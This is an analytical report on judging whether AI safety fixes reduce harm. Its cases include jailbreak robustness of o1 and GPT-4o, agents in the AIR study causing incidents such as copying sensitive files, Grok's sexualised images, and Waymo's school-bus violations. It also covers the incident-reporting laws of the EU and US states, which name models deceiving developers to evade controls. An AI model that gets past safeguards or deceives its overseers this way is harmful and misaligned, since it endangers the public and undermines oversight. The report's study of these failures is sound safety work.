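OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, but o1 had much more chemistry knowledge, so a jailbreak of o1 would probably have been more dangerous. GPT‑4o had about as much knowledge as o1 and complied with far more of the requests.

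At the time, companies often reported either what low-refusal versions of their models could do or how well the finished products resisted misuse, but not both. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic reported only capabilities, Google reported only resistance to misuse for Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI reported both for o1.

Testing a finished product on the same harmful requests with and without an attack shows how many of its failures the attack causes. If a chatbot fails on 5% of the requests without an attack and 30% with one, the attack accounts for 25 percentage points. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* makes this comparison and tries to separate real differences from differences between graders. AISI found that models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Better defences against jailbreaks would not prevent those answers.

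### When a more capable model makes each failure worse

A product can do more harm even as its safeguards become more effective. If a developer halves the number of successful jailbreaks but each one now does three times as much harm, total harm rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

Someone who gets past the guardrails of a more capable model gets nearly all of its extra ability, because the jailbreak does little damage to the model's answers. Earlier research sometimes found that jailbreaks made answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss of quality disappeared as models became more capable. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found likewise produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

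In biology, that ability can already make up for some missing expertise. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet. This doesn't mean that a novice could carry out the protocol, which is much harder than writing it.

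Models' hacking ability has increased especially steeply. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra both broke into it, while the older GPT‑5.6 Sol did not. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released products. But a jailbreak of GPT‑6.2 Astra could give an attacker abilities that the same jailbreak of GPT‑5.6 Sol would not have.

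Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

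The pause keeps the public from misusing the unreleased models through Anthropic's products, but it doesn't make the models already on the market safer. It is also a rare case of a company accepting a commercial cost because of weak guardrails before releasing a product. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. This fits AISI's finding that robustness comes from investment and doesn't automatically improve with a better model.

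Guardrails can reduce harm even if somebody eventually breaks them or builds an equally capable model without them. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Strong safeguards on a closed model could therefore keep a new hacking ability from most criminals for several months. This delay helps only if defenders use the ability in the meantime to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

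### What is known about real attackers

Some real attackers have already got help from AI. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone actors used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them in combat and daily operations, and states used them in cyberattacks. Their example of a state attack comes from a misuse report by the developer Anthropic, which described what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI.

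These cases show that misuse happens outside laboratories, but they don't give a success rate. To calculate one, a company would need to know how many people tried to misuse its product, how many succeeded and what they did next. Misuse reports and totals of closed accounts, such as the 11.4 million that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, cover only what a company detected. An attacker who gets past a filter undetected isn't counted, so weaker monitoring can make a product look less misused.

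Real attackers may also behave differently from testers. A tester looking for a universal jailbreak wants one technique that works on most requests in a field, while a criminal may need only a single answer. Criminals can spread their work across several accounts, or move to another product when one refuses. On the other hand, a tester with permission to attack a system doesn't risk arrest.

Covert tests can help estimate how much misuse goes unnoticed. If a company detected 40 of 50 realistic attacks by undercover testers and 400 attacks by real users, a rough estimate of the total number by real users would be 500 (400 ÷ 0.8). This assumes that real attackers are as easy to detect as the testers, but skilled criminals are probably harder to detect.

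GAO's tests are a small example of this approach. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account after testing had finished, and two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day, though GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. Four tests are too few to estimate a detection rate. But the investigators already had their information when the company suspended their account, so real attackers would have kept the plan even though the company could have counted one more ban.

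## When harm falls after a fix, did the fix cause it?

A fall in harm after a fix is only limited evidence that the fix caused it, because companies tend to act when harm is at its worst, and some improvement would probably have followed anyway. In one laboratory experiment, the fix clearly caused almost all of the fall. The evidence for products in real use is much weaker. Abraham and colleagues link a drop in deepfake incidents to a TikTok policy, but the drop may amount to only one or two incidents. Waymo's driverless taxis were still passing stopped school buses two months after an update, though the update may well have repaired the fault it was written for.

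### Other reasons for a fall

Suppose a product causes five incidents in an average month, and the number varies only by chance. About one month in 31 will have ten or more. If the company releases a fix after such a month, the next month will probably have about five again. The fix will seem to have halved incidents even if it did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Recorded incidents can also fall because press attention fades, even while the harm continues. They can rise when a scandal prompts people to look for them. The school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed its bus videos for Waymo cars only after an incident in Atlanta made the news, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Its bus drivers had reported nothing. A fix released in the same weeks could work well and still seem to fail, because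 people were noticing cases they used to miss.

Users may leave a product after a scandal, which lowers total harm without making any single use safer. Companies also tend to change several things at once, so even a real improvement may not be due to the change they announced.

Finally, a company may see less misuse because people its chatbot refuses switch to another chatbot. This displacement is most likely when people cause harm on purpose. By contrast, fixing a driverless car so that it stops for school buses doesn't cause another car to pass them.

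### Designs that separate the explanations

The most reliable design is a staged rollout in which a company gives the fix to randomly chosen users or vehicles first and compares them with the rest. If parents instead choose whether to link their account to a teenager's, for example, the linked teenagers may have fewer crises because their parents were already more attentive. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic update in April 2025 had this form, but it showed how much users liked the new version rather than how much harm it did.

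With figures from before and after, the comparison is:

effect of fix = (fixed group's rate after ÷ before) ÷ (unfixed group's rate after ÷ before)

Suppose harmful replies fall from 10 to 4 per 100,000 in the group with the fix and from 10 to 8 in the group without it. The rate falls to 0.4 of its starting level with the fix and 0.8 without it, so the fix halved the rate (0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5). The company's before-and-after figure would show a 60% fall, part of which would have happened anyway.

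Often everybody gets the fix on the same day. An interrupted time series then uses the product's own past as the comparison:

incidents in month *t* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × (0 before the fix, 1 after) + *d* × (months since the fix) + chance

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the trend before the fix. The fix may cause a sudden jump (*c*) or a change in the trend (*d*). This design needs many months of data from before and after the fix, and it can't separate the fix from anything else that happened at the same time. Cruise's suspension of its driverless taxis in October 2023 is about as clear as such evidence gets. Its collisions almost stopped because its driverless cars were off the road.

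Researchers can also compare the product with a similar one that did not get the fix. This removes influences that affect both, such as the news or the school calendar. But if people who want to do harm move from the fixed product to the unfixed one, the gap in harm between the two will widen and make the fix look better than it is.

All these designs need enough incidents. If a product causes an average of λ incidents per period, and they occur independently, the chance of a period with none is e^(−λ), which is 37% when λ is 1 and 5% when λ is 3. A period without incidents after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked, unless at least three incidents would have been expected without it.

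### A coding agent that stopped repeating its mistakes

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested fixes under far better conditions than any company has with a released product. They studied three AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT‑5. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. They gave the agents tasks that tended to end in harm, such as copying a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder or putting a fork in a microwave.

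Their system, AIR, checks the result of an agent's action against a written description of an incident. If they match, the agent repairs what it can, for instance by deleting the copied file, and abandons the task. It then writes a guardrail rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident. From then on, AIR compares the agent's plans with its rules and blocks any that match before the agent can act on them.

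The researchers ran a random sample of tasks three times. The agents had no guardrail rules in the first round, rules drawn from that round in the second, and a revised set in the third.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

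Most of the rival explanations don't apply here. The tasks came from a random sample, so the first round wasn't an unusually bad spell that prompted the fix. The agents had no users who could leave and no press coverage that could fade. Xiao and colleagues report no control group that repeated the tasks without the rules, which would have shown how much the count varies by itself. But if each coding task had a 54% chance of causing an incident, the total would typically vary by only about five from round to round, so the drop from 54 to 6 is too large to be chance.

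The rules therefore caused almost all of the fall in this test. Their effect elsewhere is less certain, because the agents seem to have repeated the same tasks in each round. Nine rules covered 54 coding incidents, so a typical rule stopped several different failures. But the coding tasks within each category are very similar, and the researchers say a new kind of risk usually needs a new rule.

The researchers also knew what to look for, because the tasks came with risk categories, which they used to write the incident descriptions by hand. A company, by contrast, often learns of a new failure only when a customer complains. When GPT‑5 wrote the descriptions instead, AIR detected about 85% of the coding agent's incidents.

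A guardrail can also prevent incidents by blocking useful work, since an agent that refused every task would cause none. AIR wrongly flagged none of 50 safe household tasks and none of 35 safe browser tasks, although the browser agent could complete only eight of the 35. The paper reports no such test for the coding agent, which produced the most striking result. One of its example rules blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders, even though some of those files would be harmless. The checks also made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

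### Grok and displacement

Grok began producing sexualised pictures of real people in late December 2025. The effect of a later restriction is harder to judge in this case, because people who wanted such pictures could look for another tool. Booth's figure of 6,700 an hour is an estimate for one part of the episode. To credit a restriction with a fall, someone would have to repeat the count in the same way and allow for the chance that the craze was already fading.

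In a made-up example, a restriction cuts Grok's output from 6,700 pictures an hour to 700, a fall of about 90%. If users then make 2,000 an hour with other tools, the net fall is 4,000, or about 60%. A restriction can therefore still do a lot of good when some users switch to other tools. Many people who would type a request into a chatbot won't install a separate program to do the same thing.

A retest, in which testers ask the restricted product for such pictures, can show whether the restriction works, but not how many pictures people are still making or where. Restrictions do nothing about pictures that are already circulating, so victims may go on suffering after production stops. We can't tell from the single estimate of 6,700 pictures an hour how much harm any restriction on Grok prevented.

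### TikTok's policy and the deepfake record

Abraham and colleagues looked for the effects of 22 laws, platform policies and other measures on deepfakes. They used 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated from March 2017 to September 2025. For each month they calculated:

excess risk = log(recorded incidents ÷ expected incidents)

The expected number came from a statistical model that used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public attention. It used the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to measure exposure. GitHub users can give a project a star, which is closer to a bookmark than to a record of use.

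Excess risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Recorded incidents averaged about 0.3 a month before the rise and 6.5 a month after it. A rise that large isn't chance, though the researchers concede that some of it may come from contributors searching harder for deepfakes once AI was in the news.

The cause is less clear. The paper says the break coincided with the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, but its list of tools describes Roop as the trigger of a "2023 viral explosion". The raw number of incidents also surged only in 2023. When the researchers changed how quickly they discounted old GitHub stars, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. If the estimated date of a change can shift by several months, it is risky to credit or blame an event that happened around that date.

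Only TikTok's August 2020 policy update was followed by a significant fall in excess risk in the paper's published results. Average excess risk was 1.78 standard deviations lower in the three months after the update than in the three months before (p = 0.002, corrected for testing many measures). The researchers conclude that early action by a platform worked, while later and broader frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act, could not reach anonymous users who already had the tools.

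The fall looks much smaller when counted in incidents. At about 0.3 incidents a month, three months would average 0.9 incidents, with a 41% chance (e^(−0.9)) of none. The whole effect could come from one or two incidents before the policy and none after it. The low p-value probably adds little evidence, because the test compared only three months with three others. Months without incidents would all have similar scores, so a lack of data could look like a steady low level in the test.

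The timing doesn't fit well either. The researchers' algorithm for finding lasting changes dates the start of the low period to July 2020, the month before TikTok's update. Elsewhere, they label the same period "COVID-era suppression", which is a different explanation for the fall.

Excess risk also rose by almost the same amount, 1.77 standard deviations, after Facebook launched a contest in December 2019 to improve deepfake detection. The researchers suggest that the contest led to more deepfakes being discovered, not that it made them more common. That is reasonable, but a change in discovery could also explain the fall eight months later. The rise and fall would fit a brief spike followed by a return to normal.

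Other platform policies did not appear as successful. Risk rose significantly after a cluster of early laws and platform bans around January 2020, including Facebook's ban on deepfakes. It fell slightly after platforms began labelling AI content in spring 2024, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.378). The claim that platforms succeed where governments fail therefore depends largely on TikTok's update.

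The lack of improvement after broader frameworks is weak evidence too. The researchers tested the EU's AI Act from August 2024, when it entered into force, but its first prohibitions took effect six months later and could hardly have reduced harm before then. With 6.5 incidents a month, a three-month total would typically vary by more than 20% by chance, which would hide the effect of a law that prevented a tenth of deepfake incidents.

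Abraham and colleagues say these comparisons are descriptive and warn that other events may have overlapped with the measures. Their 2025 figures show how much the results depend on adjusting for exposure. From February to September, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period they identified. But excess risk, which adjusts for exposure, was close to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. A company that had introduced a fix that February could have cited the adjusted figure as evidence of success, while its critics could have cited the count as evidence of failure. The data provide very little evidence that TikTok's policy helped, and they can't show that the later measures were useless.

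### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, gave an unusually precise account of a fault and its repair in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. Waymo's software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do, some cars stopped for a school bus but, because the software classified them as blocking it, drove on while its lights were still flashing.

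Waymo changed its software to make staying put the higher priority and installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between November 5 and November 17. The December 10 recall was a legal filing about this completed repair, so violations "after the recall" and "after the fix" are counted from different dates.

In a November 20 letter to Waymo, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, counted 19 school bus violations by the company's cars since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. The district took those five as proof that the updates weren't working. But all 19 violations happened by November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo didn't finish installing the software until November 17.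 Some or all of the cars involved in those five violations may not have had it yet.

A staged rollout could have provided a comparison between updated and older cars, but this one lasted only 12 days, which was too short. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, the expected total for both groups combined would be fewer than three.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by January 14, 2026. The table assumes that schools closed for about three weeks over Thanksgiving and the winter holidays.

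| Period | School weeks | Violations in Austin | Per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 – November 14, 2025 | 12.4 | 19 | 1.5 |
| November 15, 2025 – January 14, 2026 | about 5.7 | 5 | 0.9 |

The rate fell by about 40%, consistent with Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement", reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. But if the 24 violations had been scattered at random over these weeks, five or fewer would have occurred in the later period about 18% of the time. The fall may be real, but there are too few violations to be sure.

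One later violation had a different cause from the fault Waymo had fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed it, including one directly behind the Waymo.

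So the November update could have worked as intended without preventing this violation. Other figures suggest more than one cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations in Austin alone. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

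Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that could happen even if they had become less frequent, because the period after the fix was longer. About 13 school weeks passed between the start of Austin's school year and the end of the rollout, and about 35 between then and the new investigation. If the weekly rate had halved, 57% of incidents would still have come after the fix (17.5 ÷ 30.5). More people were also looking for violations by then.

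Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, and *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim. If true, this would be good news about the cars' later behaviour. At the winter rate of 0.9 violations a week, Austin would have had about 18 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November, so chance could not explain having none.

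But the same claim makes the November 2025 update look worse. If the incidents stopped in March along with the citations, the majority that Claims Journal describes must have happened in about 15 school weeks after the fix, compared with 13 before it. The weekly rate of known incidents would then have fallen by less than 15%, unless better detection hid a larger fall. However, incidents without citations may have continued after March, since the first case that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to a ticket.

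It is also unclear which change would have stopped the citations. The November release contained other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* reports that the district offered to run tests in a parking lot in early December, and that Waymo updated its software again a couple of weeks later. Better answers from remote assistants could also have helped. The November update probably repaired one cause, and Waymo's work as a whole may have ended the citations, but no public figures separate the effects of the individual changes.

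Austin's school-bus cameras could provide a better test because they record every driver. The district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Weekly citations to human drivers would be a good comparison, since holidays, broken cameras and changes in bus routes would affect them too. If Waymo's violations fell after an update while other drivers' did not, those factors could not explain the drop.

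### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it defended its record by saying its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Even if this is right, it doesn't show whether the school-bus fix worked, because a fleet could be much safer than human drivers around pedestrians in general and still be worse at stopping for school buses.

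The School Transportation News opinion piece reaches the opposite conclusion by counting vehicles. It says one in four Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped bus, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles, which makes Waymo's rate per vehicle about 65 times as high. But a taxi may spend most of the day on the road, while many private cars sit parked. If the average Waymo met 20 times as many stopped buses as the average private car, its rate per stopped bus would be only about three times as high.

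The fairest way to compare Waymo with other drivers is by violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's 19 violations were about 0.28% of the district's 6,700 citations. If its cars also accounted for 0.28% of encounters, they did about as well as other drivers, and if their share was smaller, they did worse. Neither Waymo nor the district has given that share.

The article also makes a more useful criticism, that only 1% of human drivers reoffend while Waymo's cars kept making the same mistake. Unlike a ticket given to one human driver, a software update should correct the whole fleet at once, so repeated violations suggest that the company hasn't found every cause.

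Crash rates per mile are similarly limited as evidence that a fix worked. Mengesha and colleagues found an encouraging fall in driverless-car crashes per mile between 2024 and 2025, but the cars' added miles may have been on easier or harder roads. A fall in a whole industry's yearly average also can't be credited to any single update or recall.

### Fixes that keep cars away from the danger

In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo first restricted where its cars could go. In one, the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. NHTSA says Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. In the other, cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA says Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could update the software.

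These measures reduce exposure. A car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway work zone, so the restriction would have caused a fall in such incidents. But the software might still be as likely to make the mistake, and the danger could return when Waymo lifts the restriction. Some of the risk may also move to ordinary streets, or to human drivers who take over the trips Waymo no longer offers.

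A fair test of the permanent fix would compare the cars' mistakes per work zone encountered before the restriction and after they return to the freeway.

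## What must companies report, and would it settle the question?

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws requires chatbot companies to publish both how often their products do harm and how much people use them. The laws that require incident reports mostly cover catastrophes or specialised systems, and the reports go to officials. Even full compliance with these laws wouldn't let the public tell whether chatbots were doing less harm.

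### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education or border control. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which presumably include the models behind ChatGPT.

Both duties concern "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this term with other definitions. The term covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A suicide after weeks of chatbot conversations could qualify, but a dangerous reply that the user ignored would not, because the definition leaves out near misses.

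The law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*) gives a company at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must then investigate and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. That rule could help investigators later determine whether a fix addressed the right fault.

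The time limit for reporting starts only when the company learns of the incident. A chatbot developer may first hear of a user's death from a newspaper or a lawsuit, in which case the official count will miss some of the same incidents as the news-based databases.

It is also unclear how much Article 73 requires today. It began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies may have little to report before then. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

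Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

Article 72 comes closer to requiring the data needed to measure a trend. Providers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, according to SpringLex's *Article 72* (2024). The European Commission has until September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plans. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models says how companies should analyse the data, so two companies could both comply but produce figures that can't be compared.

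Article 55 matters more for chatbots. Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Mengesha and colleagues object that reports under the two articles go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them. The split is now smaller, because national authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident and the 2026 amendment sends some high-risk reports straight to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission should therefore receive most of the reports, but it still doesn't have to publish them.

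The European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents* gives the purposes of Article 73 as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. These stated aims don't include measuring a trend, and a regulator can meet all of them one case at a time.

The amendment gives the AI Office strong powers over products like ChatGPT, where the same company makes the model and the product. The office can order the company to keep data and provide access to its systems, and can appoint outside experts. It could use these powers to check a company's account of a fix, but only when enforcing existing duties.

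A new amendment to EU law sets a legal standard for some guardrails. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not offer a system in the EU that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the amendment's introduction, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A company in the position of Grok's developer would therefore need evidence that its restrictions work, but the rule doesn't require it to publish that evidence.

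### What American states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027. Both apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and both require them to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
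- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

The last kind counts even if nobody gets hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. California gives companies 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

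None of the nearly 50 mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found would clearly qualify as a reportable incident. A company could truthfully report no incidents to either state for years while its chatbot gave more and more people dangerous advice. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither law requires the reports to be made public.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Audits could make a company's figures more believable, but they can't establish a trend if the company has no consistent figures to audit.

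The law that deals most directly with self-harm is California's SB 243, passed in 2025 to regulate companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts. The state will publish the data.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret. If a company makes 100,000 referrals one year and 150,000 the next, it may have more users, more users in distress or a better system for detecting distress. A fall is also hard to interpret, because the chatbot may be directing more people to a trusted adult instead, as ChatGPT for Teens did.

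The table compares these laws with California's rules for testing driverless cars.

| Rules | Which harms count | Must companies report exposure? | Does the public see the reports? | Could the public compute a trend in harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | Deaths and other serious harm | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Catastrophes, some breaches and losses of control, dangerous deception | No | No | No |
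| SB 243 | None directly; companies count crisis referrals | No | Yes | No, only a trend in referrals |
| California's driverless-car testing rules | Collisions | Yes, in miles | Yes | Yes |

Driverless cars show that a law can require companies to report both figures needed for a harm rate: the number of harms and the amount of use. Both are easier to measure for cars, because collisions are usually obvious and miles are a standard unit. For chatbots, a regulator would first have to decide what counts as a harmful conversation.

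### What companies do after an incident

Two studies from 2026 use news reports to examine what companies do when something goes wrong. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, excluding scams and other deliberate misuse. They used software to search the reports for signs that companies had followed the AI Act and two other sets of rules.

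The researchers found no evidence of ongoing monitoring in 77.1% of incidents. Among incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report to the authorities. But companies had recalled, suspended or withdrawn something in 57.5% of all incidents, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. This fits the complaint of families and campaigners that fixes come too late.

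The first two percentages don't show that companies broke the law. The incidents date from 2020 to 2026, so nearly all happened before Articles 72 and 73 applied, and many happened outside Europe. Journalists also rarely describe a company's monitoring, so a company could have monitored its product carefully without news reports mentioning it.

Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on a comparison between incidents that companies detected themselves and those that outsiders revealed. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of these, 87.5% at least partly met the monitoring standard, against 5.3% of the rest. The researchers warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that their test for monitoring took into account how the incident was discovered, so an incident that the company had found itself was likely to pass almost by definition.

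The finding that outsiders detected 95% of incidents also reflects the database more than it reflects companies, because an incident that a company finds and fixes quietly is unlikely to make the news. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents, which suggests that automated monitors caught most of the others. Many of those incidents were probably service faults rather than injuries, but the way incidents are detected can look very different from inside a company.

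Popchanovska and colleagues reviewed reported responses in three collections and found a similar emphasis on visible reactions. Between 77% and 81% of the entries they classified mentioned a restriction or correction, legal action, a financial measure or a denial. They argue that denial can prolong harm because it delays the information regulators and courts need to act.

Neither study followed a product to see whether the same failure came back. To do that, researchers would need the date of each fix, the version it applied to and a count of later failures. Waymo's recall report and Austin's bus cameras provided some of this information.

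### What a more useful report would contain

Rao and colleagues at NIST collected many of the practical obstacles to monitoring. Besides the missing standards and the databases driven by news coverage, workshop participants said it was unclear where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, or what to do with an anomaly they found. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. The publication imposes no duties, but it shows that a law requiring "monitoring" without further detail would leave companies to settle most of the difficult questions themselves.

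A shared definition of an incident would be a first step. The European Commission (2025) says its monitoring aims to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible", but the OECD counts any injury, while the EU counts only serious harm to health. Sidhu and colleagues also ask when repeated failures should count as one incident or many. The number of school-bus violations is more useful for judging Waymo's software update than the AI Incident Database's single entry.

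Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template, and want companies to record how people used the system and how its design changed after release. Such records would help investigators connect a fall in failures with a particular fix. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, although other high-risk industries do. Near misses are useful because they are more common than deaths. A company that knows of one or two deaths a year can't tell from those deaths whether a fix worked, but it might have thousands of dangerous replies to count.

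Companies need to report exposure alongside those counts, as the framework of Mengesha and colleagues shows. A monthly table could give the number of conversations about self-harm, the number that went badly and the model in use. Anyone could then calculate the rate and the total, and see whether growth in use had cancelled out an improvement in the rate.

Companies would also have to keep the same measures from one release to the next, or at least apply both the old and new measures to one release. In a made-up example, an old grading program finds 20 bad replies per 100,000 from one model. The company then introduces a stricter grader, which finds 24 per 100,000 from the next model. The new model looks 20% worse, but if the stricter grader would have found 32 per 100,000 in the old model's replies, the new model is 25% better (24 ÷ 32 = 0.75). The company could check this by running the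 new grader on a stored sample of the old model's replies. Deployment simulation could also compare both models on the same conversations.

Publishing the grader's error rate matters just as much when failures are rare. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies are bad, and a grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless replies. It will flag about 110 replies, about 100 of them harmless. If a fix then halves the number of bad replies, the flagged total will drop only to about 105, so the published figure will fall by less than 5%.

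Outsiders could correct this error by reading a sample of the flagged replies, along with a large random sample of the others to estimate how many bad replies the grader missed. This is the best argument for giving independent researchers access to real conversations, because they can't check the accuracy of a company's own count using public chat collections or made-up teenage users.

Independent testers could also run the same tests before and after each major update, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did. If companies gave them advance notice and temporary access to the old version, they could be more certain which change they were testing. They could keep some prompts secret so that a company couldn't improve its score by fixing individual answers.

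Together, these measures could largely settle whether a chatbot's replies are getting better and whether the total number of bad replies is falling. They would show much less about injuries. To track those, researchers would need regular surveys of users, or hospital or coroners' records that mention chatbot use. To credit an improvement to a particular fix, researchers would also need results from a staged rollout.

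### What aviation reporting can teach

Official reporting can capture most incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine industries in the United States and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. It cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most of those reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed.

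Knowing what percentage of collisions get reported is almost as valuable as having the reports. If 910 collisions are on record and 91% get reported, there were about 1,000. Nobody can make this correction for chatbots, because the percentage of incidents that get reported is unknown.

Harm from a chatbot can be harder to report than a bird strike. A bird strike often leaves physical evidence, and the pilots who notice it know what happened. A person who acts on a chatbot's bad advice may never realise it was bad, or may be too ashamed to tell anyone. Even if the conversation was saved, it may be impossible to tell whether it caused an injury.

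### Privacy, cost and legal risk

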